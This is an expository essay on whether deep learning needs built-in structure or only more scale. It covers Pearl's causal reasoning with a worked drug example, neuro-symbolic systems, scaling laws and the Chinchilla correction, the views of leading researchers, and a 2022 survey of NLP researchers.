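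DeepMind's game programs offer a partial test of this view. The company wrote that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from a blank slate, but Marcus disagreed because its programmers had supplied the rules, the search procedure, convolutional layers suited to the board and a way to exploit the board's symmetry. An earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had none of these aids except convolutional layers, and Marcus suspected that it couldn't have learned Go. He expected that a system able to play both board games and Atari games would probably need more built-in machinery than either system had.

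In 2019 DeepMind announced MuZero, which matched its predecessor at Go, chess and shogi and beat earlier programs on a set of 57 Atari games. It learned a model of each game by playing, without a description of the rules. This counts against Marcus's expectation. But MuZero still had a built-in search procedure, a general method for planning ahead, and DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.

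### Pearl on seeing, acting and imagining

Pearl turned to cause and effect after the work on reasoning with probabilities that largely won him the Turing Award. He told Ford that deep learning is "curve fitting", because even the most intricate network only fits a function to data points. He meant this as a description of its limits, not an insult. In his view, such a system can learn which things tend to occur together (association), but not what will happen if someone acts (intervention) or what would have happened if they had acted differently (counterfactuals).

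Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of an illness and half with a severe form. The doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases.

| Illness | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Didn't take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

A network trained only on who took the drug and who recovered would learn that 50 percent of patients recover with the drug and 70 percent without it. As predictions about patients whose doctors decide in the usual way, these figures are correct. As advice they are terrible, because the drug raises the recovery rate from 80 to 90 percent in mild cases and from 30 to 40 percent in severe ones. To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, you have to weight each group by its share of all patients,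 which is one half:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

The "do" is Pearl's notation for an action rather than an observation. A network could do this calculation if it had each patient's severity and someone told it which average to take, but the records don't contain that instruction. The same table could have come from an experiment in which a coin toss decided who took the drug and the drug itself caused severe illness, so that 400 of the 500 who took it became severely ill, compared with 100 of the others. The plain figures of 50 and 70 percent would then be the right ones, and the drug would be harmful. Because the table is identical in both cases, more data of the same kind wouldn't show which average to use. That depends on whether severity came before the drug or after it, and Pearl wants machines to store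 that sort of knowledge in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

Counterfactual questions need more than experimental data. In the first version of the example, we might ask whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. An experiment can establish that 40 percent of such patients recover with the drug and 30 percent without it, but the answer also depends on an assumption about how the drug works. If the drug never prevents a recovery, everyone who would recover without it would also recover with it, so the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75 percent. If the drug cures some patients and prevents others from recovering, the chance could be as low as zero.

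The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a system that learns only from records. A system that can act can overcome part of this limit, as Bengio hoped. When Ford raised this, Pearl replied that reinforcement learning teaches a machine only about actions it has seen, whereas people can work out what a ban on cigarettes might do before anyone has tried one.

Language models can also learn about causes from their training text, which is full of causal conclusions that people have already reached. Pearl told Ford that people once blamed malaria on bad air and would have worn a mask in a swamp, while today they would take a mosquito net. A language model can pick up the modern theory by reading about it. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which caused which. It was right 97 percent of the time, although it had memorised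 part of the test. That same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues used letters instead of real variables and asked 17 models what followed from a set of correlations. The models did little better than chance. Models have since improved a great deal at long chains of reasoning, so the second result may not hold for newer ones.

Pearl has since given much the same account, saying in an interview that language models summarise models of the world that people have written down, rather than discovering them from data. He pointed out that language models take in doctors' interpretations of a hospital's figures, not the raw figures. He still thinks that making the models larger won't overcome the mathematical limits. He is right about discovery from observations alone, but the limits matter less for the many practical questions whose answers somebody has already published.

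### Tenenbaum on programs that model the world

Tenenbaum started by asking how people learn so much from so few examples. He drew on the work of Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist who showed that babies of two or three months already expect objects to keep existing when out of sight. In his view, babies begin with a basic grasp of objects and of other people's goals, and learning builds on it. He told Ford that a robot with the mind of an 18-month-old would already count as a kind of AGI.

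Tenenbaum wanted to combine the three main traditions of AI (symbols, probability and neural networks) and thought probabilistic programs were the best way to do it. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with some random steps, which describes how a situation might have come about. For example, to estimate whether a stack of blocks will fall, a program can take the blocks' apparent positions, add small random errors because eyesight isn't perfect, and run a rough physics simulation. If the stack falls in 70 of 100 runs, the program puts the chance of a fall at 70 percent. Tenenbaum and his colleagues think people's intuitive physics works roughly this way.

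The same method can work backwards, from what someone does to what they want. Say Ann keeps apples in the right-hand cupboard and crisps in the left, and wants one or the other with equal probability. The program assumes that she goes to the cupboard where she thinks the food is 90 percent of the time. If she goes right, the chance that she wants an apple is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

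If somebody swapped the food while Ann was out, the program would still infer that she wants an apple, because it represents what she believes separately from what is true. A system that had only learned that people walk towards what they want would infer that she wants crisps. Tenenbaum told Ford that his group had used such programs to predict how people, including young children, interpret others' actions.

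Mao, Gan, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2019) tested a related hybrid in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*. Their system answers questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, such as "How many red cubes are there?" One network finds the objects and turns each into a vector. Another translates the question into a short program, which in this case picks out the red objects, then the cubes among them, and counts the result. A hand-written component runs the program. It works with probabilities, so if four objects have chances of 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.01 of being red cubes, it adds these to get 1.99 and answers 2.

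Because each step is ordinary arithmetic, backpropagation can pass the error back through the program to the vision network. The system can therefore learn what "red" looks like from questions and answers, without labels on the objects. The researchers compared the percentage of questions it answered correctly with that of two purely neural systems, MAC and TbD.

| System | Trained on all the images | Trained on 10 percent of them |
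|---|---|---|
| Concept learner | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |

The hybrid did much better when data was scarce, but had no real advantage when data was plentiful. It also handled unfamiliar combinations better. After training on pictures with fewer than six objects and on simple questions, it scored 98.8 percent on larger scenes and harder questions, compared with 91.9 percent for TbD.

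However, the comparison overstates the hybrid's advantage. Mao and colleagues had written the program language to suit these questions, so the system didn't have to learn what counting is or how to combine steps. Its object finder had also been trained separately on 4,000 similar pictures with boxes drawn around the objects. On photographs, where the questions are less tidy, the hybrid did only about as well as ordinary networks. The experiment shows that the right built-in structure can greatly reduce the data a system needs, but someone has to know what that structure is. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) returns to the same design and again stresses how well it carries over from simple scenes to complex ones.

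Tenenbaum still wants AI systems to use an explicit model of a situation, but in more recent work he and his collaborators have a language model write it instead of writing it by hand. In July 2025 Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins, Tenenbaum and colleagues described a system in which a language model reads about a situation and writes a small probabilistic program to fit it. A standard procedure then runs the program. On stories about invented sporting contests, the system's judgements were closer to people's than those of the language model alone.

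### Etzioni and the Allen Institute

Etzioni argued that success at recognising patterns had left other problems open, but he didn't have a preferred mechanism for solving them, like Pearl's diagrams or Tenenbaum's programs. His institute worked on some of these problems directly, and one of its projects, Mosaic, aimed to give computers common sense. When Ford asked Marcus which project was closest to the path to AGI, Marcus chose Mosaic because it was trying to collect facts that nobody bothers to write down, such as that toasters are smaller than cars. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had been trying to put such knowledge into symbolic form since the 1980s, and Marcus said that by most accounts it hadn't worked very well.

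In 2019 Antoine Bosselut and colleagues, some of them at the Allen Institute for AI, trained a language model to produce new common-sense statements. Its training data were large collections of such statements, which a symbolic system would once have looked up. For one collection, people judged 77.5 percent of the model's best new statements to be correct.

In 2016 Etzioni's institute ran a contest for programs to answer multiple-choice questions from American eighth-grade science exams, and the best scored 59 percent. Marcus recommended the test because it might push AI beyond supervised learning, since some of the questions need inference as well as facts. Three years later the institute's own program, Aristo, scored over 90 percent on the questions without diagrams in the New York version. Much of the improvement came from new pretrained language models. A multiple-choice exam can't prove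 that a machine has common sense, but the institute had chosen this one because it looked difficult for pattern recognition.

### Whether a network can learn to reason

If reasoning is a skill like any other, a network may be able to learn it from enough practice. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a pretrained language model further using only reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on a set of American competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. It began to write longer solutions, check them and try other approaches, although the extra training included no examples of this.

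That is strong evidence against the idea that engineers must build in the rules of logic. But the training still involved symbols. An ordinary program checked the model's final answers and set the reward, and the pretraining data had included a great deal of human reasoning.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. The models managed small stacks but failed completely on larger ones, even when the researchers told them the procedure for solving the puzzle. Marcus pointed out that a computer had solved it in 1957.

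Critics replied that the Tower of Hanoi test measured whether a model would keep writing out hundreds of moves. They were partly right, but a child who understands the procedure can usually follow it beyond seven or eight discs if given enough paper, and an ordinary program can follow it indefinitely. A language model can also write that program. To move n discs, the program only has to move n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, then put the n − 1 back on top. This is a rule with a variable, which Marcus thought networks lacked. The model can state the rule correctly and still be unreliable at carrying it out a thousand times.

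### Whether models that use tools are hybrids

Many language models can now run the programs they write. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had become hybrids because they use a symbolic program, such as a code interpreter, for part of the work.

OpenAI reported that spring that its small model o4-mini scored 92.7 percent on that year's edition of the same mathematics competition without tools, and 99.5 percent with a code interpreter. On this test, the interpreter removed most of the errors, but the network could solve most of the problems without it.

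In other systems the symbolic part does more. AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A symbolic engine works out everything that follows from a diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. The engine solved 14 of 30 problems alone, 18 with hints that people had programmed, and 25 with the language model. GPT-4 solved none when asked to write whole proofs by itself. These results strongly support the case for hybrids.

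DeepMind used a similar division of labour for other kinds of mathematics. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and in July 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard without needing a symbolic checker, writing their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said its model had used no tools.

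Marcus is right that a model with a code interpreter is a hybrid in the ordinary sense, and that hybrids often do better than networks alone. But in 2018 he made a stronger claim, that networks couldn't generalise properly unless variables and operations on them were built in. The tool-using models don't support this. Nobody built Marcus's ten components into them, and they learned to write programs largely by training on programs people had written. Further training taught them when to run one. This looks more like a network that has learned to use symbols as external tools, as people use a calculator. It also reverses the arrangement that Hinton had mocked, since the neural network now controls the symbolic program, which does the routine work.

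Symbols still have an advantage when a mistake would have serious consequences. Human judges had to read the gold-medal proofs to judge whether they were correct, whereas the proof checker Lean can check a formal proof of any length mechanically. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

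## The view that larger models and more computation will be enough

During the 2020s, researchers at some of the largest AI companies began to argue that most of what deep learning lacked would come from scale, meaning larger networks, more data and more computation. Almost none of the researchers Martin Ford interviewed in 2018 had said this. Hassabis came closest when he said that reinforcement learning seemed sufficient once researchers scaled it up, but he also listed several missing abilities. Ford interviewed nobody from OpenAI, which then employed Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who became two of the best-known supporters of scaling.

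The idea dates back to at least 2012. In *Rule of the Robots* (2021), Ford recalls Hinton telling the *New York Times* that year that deep learning "scales beautifully" and that you basically just had to keep making it bigger and faster.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known general argument for relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His argument starts from the falling price of computing. During a research project of a few years, a team's computers stay roughly the same, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, computers become far more powerful, and methods that can use the extra power overtake methods that depend on human knowledge.

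He gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened twenty years later in Go, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced features that people had designed.

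Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, and he names search and learning as the two that seem to keep improving with more computation. He warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents. Marcus had recommended building in several of these a year earlier.

Four examples that Sutton chose himself can't establish a law, and in the last one he admits that vision networks still have convolution built in. His claim is also narrower than many people who later cited it assumed. He was predicting which kind of method wins over decades, and he didn't say that any existing method would reach AGI if it were made larger. In 2025 he called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that needn't hold for the next 70.

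### The scaling laws

A year after Sutton's essay, researchers at OpenAI measured how much extra computation improves language models, which predict the next token by giving a probability to every possible token. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5 percent.

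In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues found that this loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the network, the amount of text or the computation used in training. The relationships were power laws, so each tenfold increase in network size, for example, shrank the loss by the same factor. Some held across a more than ten-millionfold increase. The shape of the network, such as its number of layers, mattered little.

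Their results suggested using most of any extra computation to train a larger network. A team with ten times the computation should make its network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Companies followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years learned from about 300 billion tokens each, whatever their size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. Training normally takes large steps at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of steps for all their runs, so a run that they measured partway through hadn't yet had its small final steps and looked worse than a run designed to be short. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained over 400 models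 with schedules of the right length and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because language is partly unpredictable. After "She put the kettle on to make some", for example, the next word could be "tea" or "coffee". The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

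DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens of text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the company could train a network a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text with roughly the same computation. It trained such a network and called it Chinchilla. The table shows what the formula gives for both models, first with the published constants and then with corrected ones.

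| | Gopher, 2022 constants | Chinchilla, 2022 constants | Gopher, corrected | Chinchilla, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla's smaller network hurts its performance a little, but the extra training text more than makes up for this. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This is good evidence for the approach, because DeepMind chose Chinchilla's size before training it, based on experiments with smaller models, the largest of which had about 16 billion weights.

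The corrected constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots on a published graph. The 2022 formula fitted these points badly for two reasons. The 2022 paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13 percent. The fitting software had also stopped before it found the best values, as one of the original authors confirmed. Stopping early also made the reported error margins far too narrow, since margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs.

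The correction did not change the main advice. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio it chose for Chinchilla. The new constants give about 20, which agrees with both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice still holds. But a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Companies often train small models on far more text per weight because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

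Other scaling laws deserve more caution. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on the subject, found that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly, and that many papers don't report enough detail for anyone to check their results.

### From prediction error to abilities

The formula predicts an average over all the tokens in a body of text, and it's hard to infer a model's abilities from that average. A successor to Chinchilla with ten times the weights and ten times the text would take a hundred times the computation to train. With the corrected constants, the loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.89, and the typical probability given to the right token would rise from about 13.9 to 15.2 percent. Those figures don't indicate whether the new model could do long division or find a fault in a program.

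Addition problems make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model can get much better at them while its average loss barely changes. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 in several sizes. The version with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10 percent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got about 80 percent.

Part of such a jump can come from how researchers score the answers, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. If a model gets each digit right 80 percent of the time, it will get all of a ten-digit answer right about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95 percent per digit, the figure is about 60 percent. The underlying skill has improved gradually, but for somebody who needs whole answers, a model that usually failed now often succeeds. To predict that change, you would have to measure progress on the skill itself, which the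 average loss doesn't measure.

### What Sutskever and Amodei argued

Supporters of scaling argued that learning to predict text should lead to general abilities. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had been one of the two students behind the 2012 image recognition system, explained why to Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023, in one of the interviews behind *The Scaling Era*. Patel asked about the objection that a model trained to predict human writing could never surpass people. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. He said you could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight would do, even if no such person exists. Around the same time, he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a model has to follow the plot of a detective novel to predict the culprit's name on the last page.

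This argument works for a perfect predictor but is less convincing for real ones. The culprit's name is one token in a novel of perhaps 100,000, and a network can reduce its average error in many easier ways before it learns to solve crimes.

Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Patel asked him in August 2023 why scaling works, he said that nobody really knew and that it was almost entirely an empirical fact. He thought the average loss was much easier to predict than when a model would learn arithmetic or programming, and compared this to knowing the climate without knowing the weather on a particular day. Hassabis took a middle position in his conversation with Patel in early 2024. He said that whether scaling would stop bringing improvements was an empirical question, so his company would push it as far as possible while also looking for new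 ideas.

The case for this view rested on a trend that had continued for longer than most people expected and showed no clear sign of ending soon. It did not include a theory of why more computation should produce general intelligence.

### Scaling beyond pretraining

At first "scaling" mostly meant pretraining larger models on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The company reported that o1 improved steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation on each question. On a difficult American mathematics competition, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. O1 solved 83 percent when it gave its most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.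 The improvement from 74 to 93 percent took more computation when answering but no further training of o1 itself.

Supporters then extended their account beyond pretraining. In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that companies had mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and had since added a stage of reinforcement learning. He said they were still spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million could bring huge gains. A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Even this optimistic rule implies steeply rising costs, because each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor.

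This may no longer be the same claim. If pretraining slows down and researchers find something else to scale up, supporters can say that scaling has continued, and it is hard to imagine a result that would prove them wrong. Amodei says he always meant the broader version. He told Patel in February 2026 that he had argued in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that only a few things matter, including computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training and a goal that can be scaled up. He counted both predicting text and earning rewards as goals of that kind. He also said that reinforcement learning was showing the same steady gains as pretraining had.

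There is less evidence that reinforcement learning scales as predictably as pretraining. Independent researchers had confirmed the main findings on pretraining, and DeepMind had used experiments with smaller models to find a good size for Chinchilla before training it. Patel said he knew of no equally clean relationship for reinforcement learning when he interviewed Sutskever in November 2025 for *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

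### Pesenti's warning about cost

The first prominent doubts from inside the industry were about money. Ford quotes Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's vice president of AI, who told *Wired* in December 2019 that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year. He said an experiment might already cost seven figures, but nine or ten figures were impossible because "nobody can afford that". He also said the field would hit a wall at some point and in many ways already had.

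Pesenti agreed that larger systems worked better and could solve broader tasks. His only objection was that companies could not keep paying for them if costs grew tenfold every year. Costs did rise past the limit he expected. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and Amodei said a year later that models costing about $1 billion were in training. But Pesenti was right that tenfold annual growth could not continue, since it would have turned a million-dollar experiment in 2019 into a ten-trillion-dollar one by 2026.

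Ford went further than Pesenti, writing in 2021 that scaling was beginning to falter and would probably not be enough even if companies could afford it. One of his reasons was that a DeepMind program played the Atari game Breakout at a superhuman level, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. His forecast that scaling would soon stop being the main source of progress fit poorly with the language models of the following years, but his worry about how programs handle unfamiliar situations has lasted.

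### Sutskever on generalisation

By 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that does research without selling products. In his November interview with Patel, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because they knew that more data and computation would give them a better model, which made it a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of text for pretraining is finite, and he didn't believe that a hundred times the scale would transform everything.

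Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought the models were like the first, only more so. He suspected that companies made this worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resembled the public tests they wanted to do well on.

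He also considered whether evolution might explain why people learn so quickly. It could explain how quickly we learn to see and move, since our ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He inferred that the brain has a better general method of learning, which researchers could in principle discover.

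Sutskever said that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder added this clarification to *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) two days after its first report on the interview. Headlines about "the end of scaling" made his position sound more extreme. He also remained confident in neural networks. When Patel suggested that one technique might be too hard to learn, Sutskever told him that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

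Sutskever's view suits his company, which has raised $3 billion and can't outspend its rivals. He argued that it didn't need to, because the 2012 image network ran on two graphics chips and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after researchers had shown that it worked with more and more computation, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever wouldn't describe his own idea for better generalisation, so nobody outside the company can judge it.

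### Sutton and Karpathy on language models

Many people had used Sutton's essay to justify ever larger language models. Sutton didn't accept this argument when Patel put it to him in September 2025, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. He agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they also put in a great deal of human knowledge, which he had warned against. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and thought this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

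Sutton thought that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world if it acts. A system that acts and sees the result can detect its errors and adjust. A language model in use doesn't update its weights this way, and he thought it had no real goal that would make one answer better than another.

Patel asked why companies couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said they could in principle, but that researchers who begin with human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to those with more scalable methods. He admitted he was speculating about the reason. DeepMind's Go programs support his view, since the version that learned without human games became the stronger one. The results with o1 and DeepSeek's model count against it, because both began with human text and improved enormously through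 trial and error. In response to a similar point about the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics is closer to calculation, whereas the consequences of actions in the real world have to be learned.

Sutton denies that language models are the right thing to scale. He accepts that simple, general methods improve with computation, and in the same interview he said that they had "just totally won" against methods based on human knowledge. He was also surprised by how well neural networks had handled language.

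Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on computer vision, disagreed with Sutton about whether a program should start from a pretrained language model. He told Patel in October 2025, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that at OpenAI he had worked on a program meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It made almost no progress, because a program that presses keys at random rarely earns a reward it can learn from. Similar programs work much better today because they start from a pretrained language model.

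Like Marcus, Karpathy thought that animals owe much of their ability to evolution rather than experience. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a network enough built-in ability for reinforcement learning to build on.

He disagreed mainly with the industry's timetable. Companies had announced a year of agents, but he expected a decade of them, because agents still couldn't remember what users told them or use a computer reliably. He considered these problems difficult but solvable. He also doubted that more knowledge was always better. He said models rely too much on what they memorized from the internet, and he wanted to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems. If he's right, progress depends partly on storing less knowledge in models, which is hard to reconcile with expecting progress simply from making them bigger.

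### The position in late 2026

Progress has not slowed since those interviews. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale by estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before.

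That is strong evidence against the expectation of an early stall. It supports the broader version of the scaling claim better than the original one, since the faster growth began around the time companies added reinforcement learning and longer thinking to pretraining. The index can't separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods. It is also built from tests, so it can't settle Sutskever's complaint that models do better on tests than in ordinary work.

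The companies now write about AI systems that help build their successors. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there had been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI could do. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. That same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

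This gives supporters of scaling a possible answer to Sutskever. If the missing ingredient is a new idea, enough computation might power the research that finds it. So far the evidence is weak. OpenAI said people still set its research priorities. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

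## How many researchers hold each view: surveys of the field

Interviews with prominent people can't show how common their views are, but two surveys have directly asked several hundred researchers about scaling. Most respondents in both doubted that larger versions of existing systems would be enough. But the respondents were volunteers and mostly academics. People with very different ideas about what AI needs could also have given the same answer.

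### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT appeared. It targeted everyone who had co-written at least two papers in the main NLP venues in the previous three years. The researchers advertised it on Twitter, by email and at a conference, and promised $10 to charity for each reply. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5 percent) took part.

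Respondents read short statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had no neutral option but could decline to take a side. The strongest statement about scale was that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17 percent of those who took a side agreed or weakly agreed.

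After each group of statements, respondents also guessed what share of the target group would agree. The table gives shortened versions of the statements relevant to deep learning's prospects.

| Statement | Agreed (%) | Average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17 | 47 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50 | 38 |
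| Strong built-in assumptions designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51 | 37 |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61 | 42 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57 | 57 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51 | 49 |

The scaling statement was easy to reject, because a single important problem that needs a new idea would make it false. The statement about linguistic structure was easier to accept, because it concerned only "some" problems. But wording probably doesn't explain all of the scepticism. Survey respondents have some tendency to agree with any statement they are given, which would have raised the 17 percent figure.

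Many respondents rejected the scaling statement without siding with Marcus. Since 83 percent rejected it and only 50 percent thought linguistic structure would be necessary, about a third or more thought existing techniques insufficient without thinking that linguistic structure was the missing part. Bengio and LeCun hold views of that kind. Many respondents also expected a lot from scale without thinking it sufficient. When Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 27 percent chose larger hardware and datasets. The only more popular answer, at 33 percent, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks.

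### How researchers misjudged their colleagues

Respondents guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would accept the scaling statement, almost three times the share who did. This was the largest gap in the survey. Part of it may come from how the guesses were collected. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to pick one of five ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and counted each range as its midpoint. If respondents who had no idea picked the middle range, their guesses counted as 50 percent, and enough of these would pull the average towards 50.

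That can't explain the guesses about linguistic structure, though. Half of the respondents thought it would be necessary, but the average guess was 38 percent, which is further from the middle than the true figure. The same thing happened with assumptions designed by experts. Respondents seem to have thought their colleagues had more faith in scale, and less in linguistics, than they really had. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling had given a false impression of what most researchers thought.

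The guesses may instead have been right about the field, and the sample unrepresentative. About 73 percent of respondents worked in academia and 22 percent in industry, where support for scaling may be more common. In the extreme case where everyone who agreed with the scaling statement worked in industry, about 77 percent of industry respondents (0.17 ÷ 0.22) agreed. If industry made up half of the field, overall support would then be about 39 percent, still below the guessed 47 percent.

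The sample also overrepresented the United States and underrepresented China. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, while China accounted for 3 percent of respondents and 9 percent of members. The researchers noticed this during the survey, so they posted the survey on WeChat and emailed many prominent authors in Asia, but few replied. They decided not to give the Asian answers extra weight, because the few people who had replied might not be typical of the rest.

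Some psychologists think that comparing people's answers with their guesses about how others will answer can reveal the truth. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that it is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered, so "no" turns out to be more popular than predicted. Here the rule would favour the view that scaling isn't enough. Michael and colleagues mention the rule but don't rely on it, because it works best when an informed minority already knows the answer. In 2022 nobody knew what scaling would achieve by the end of the century.

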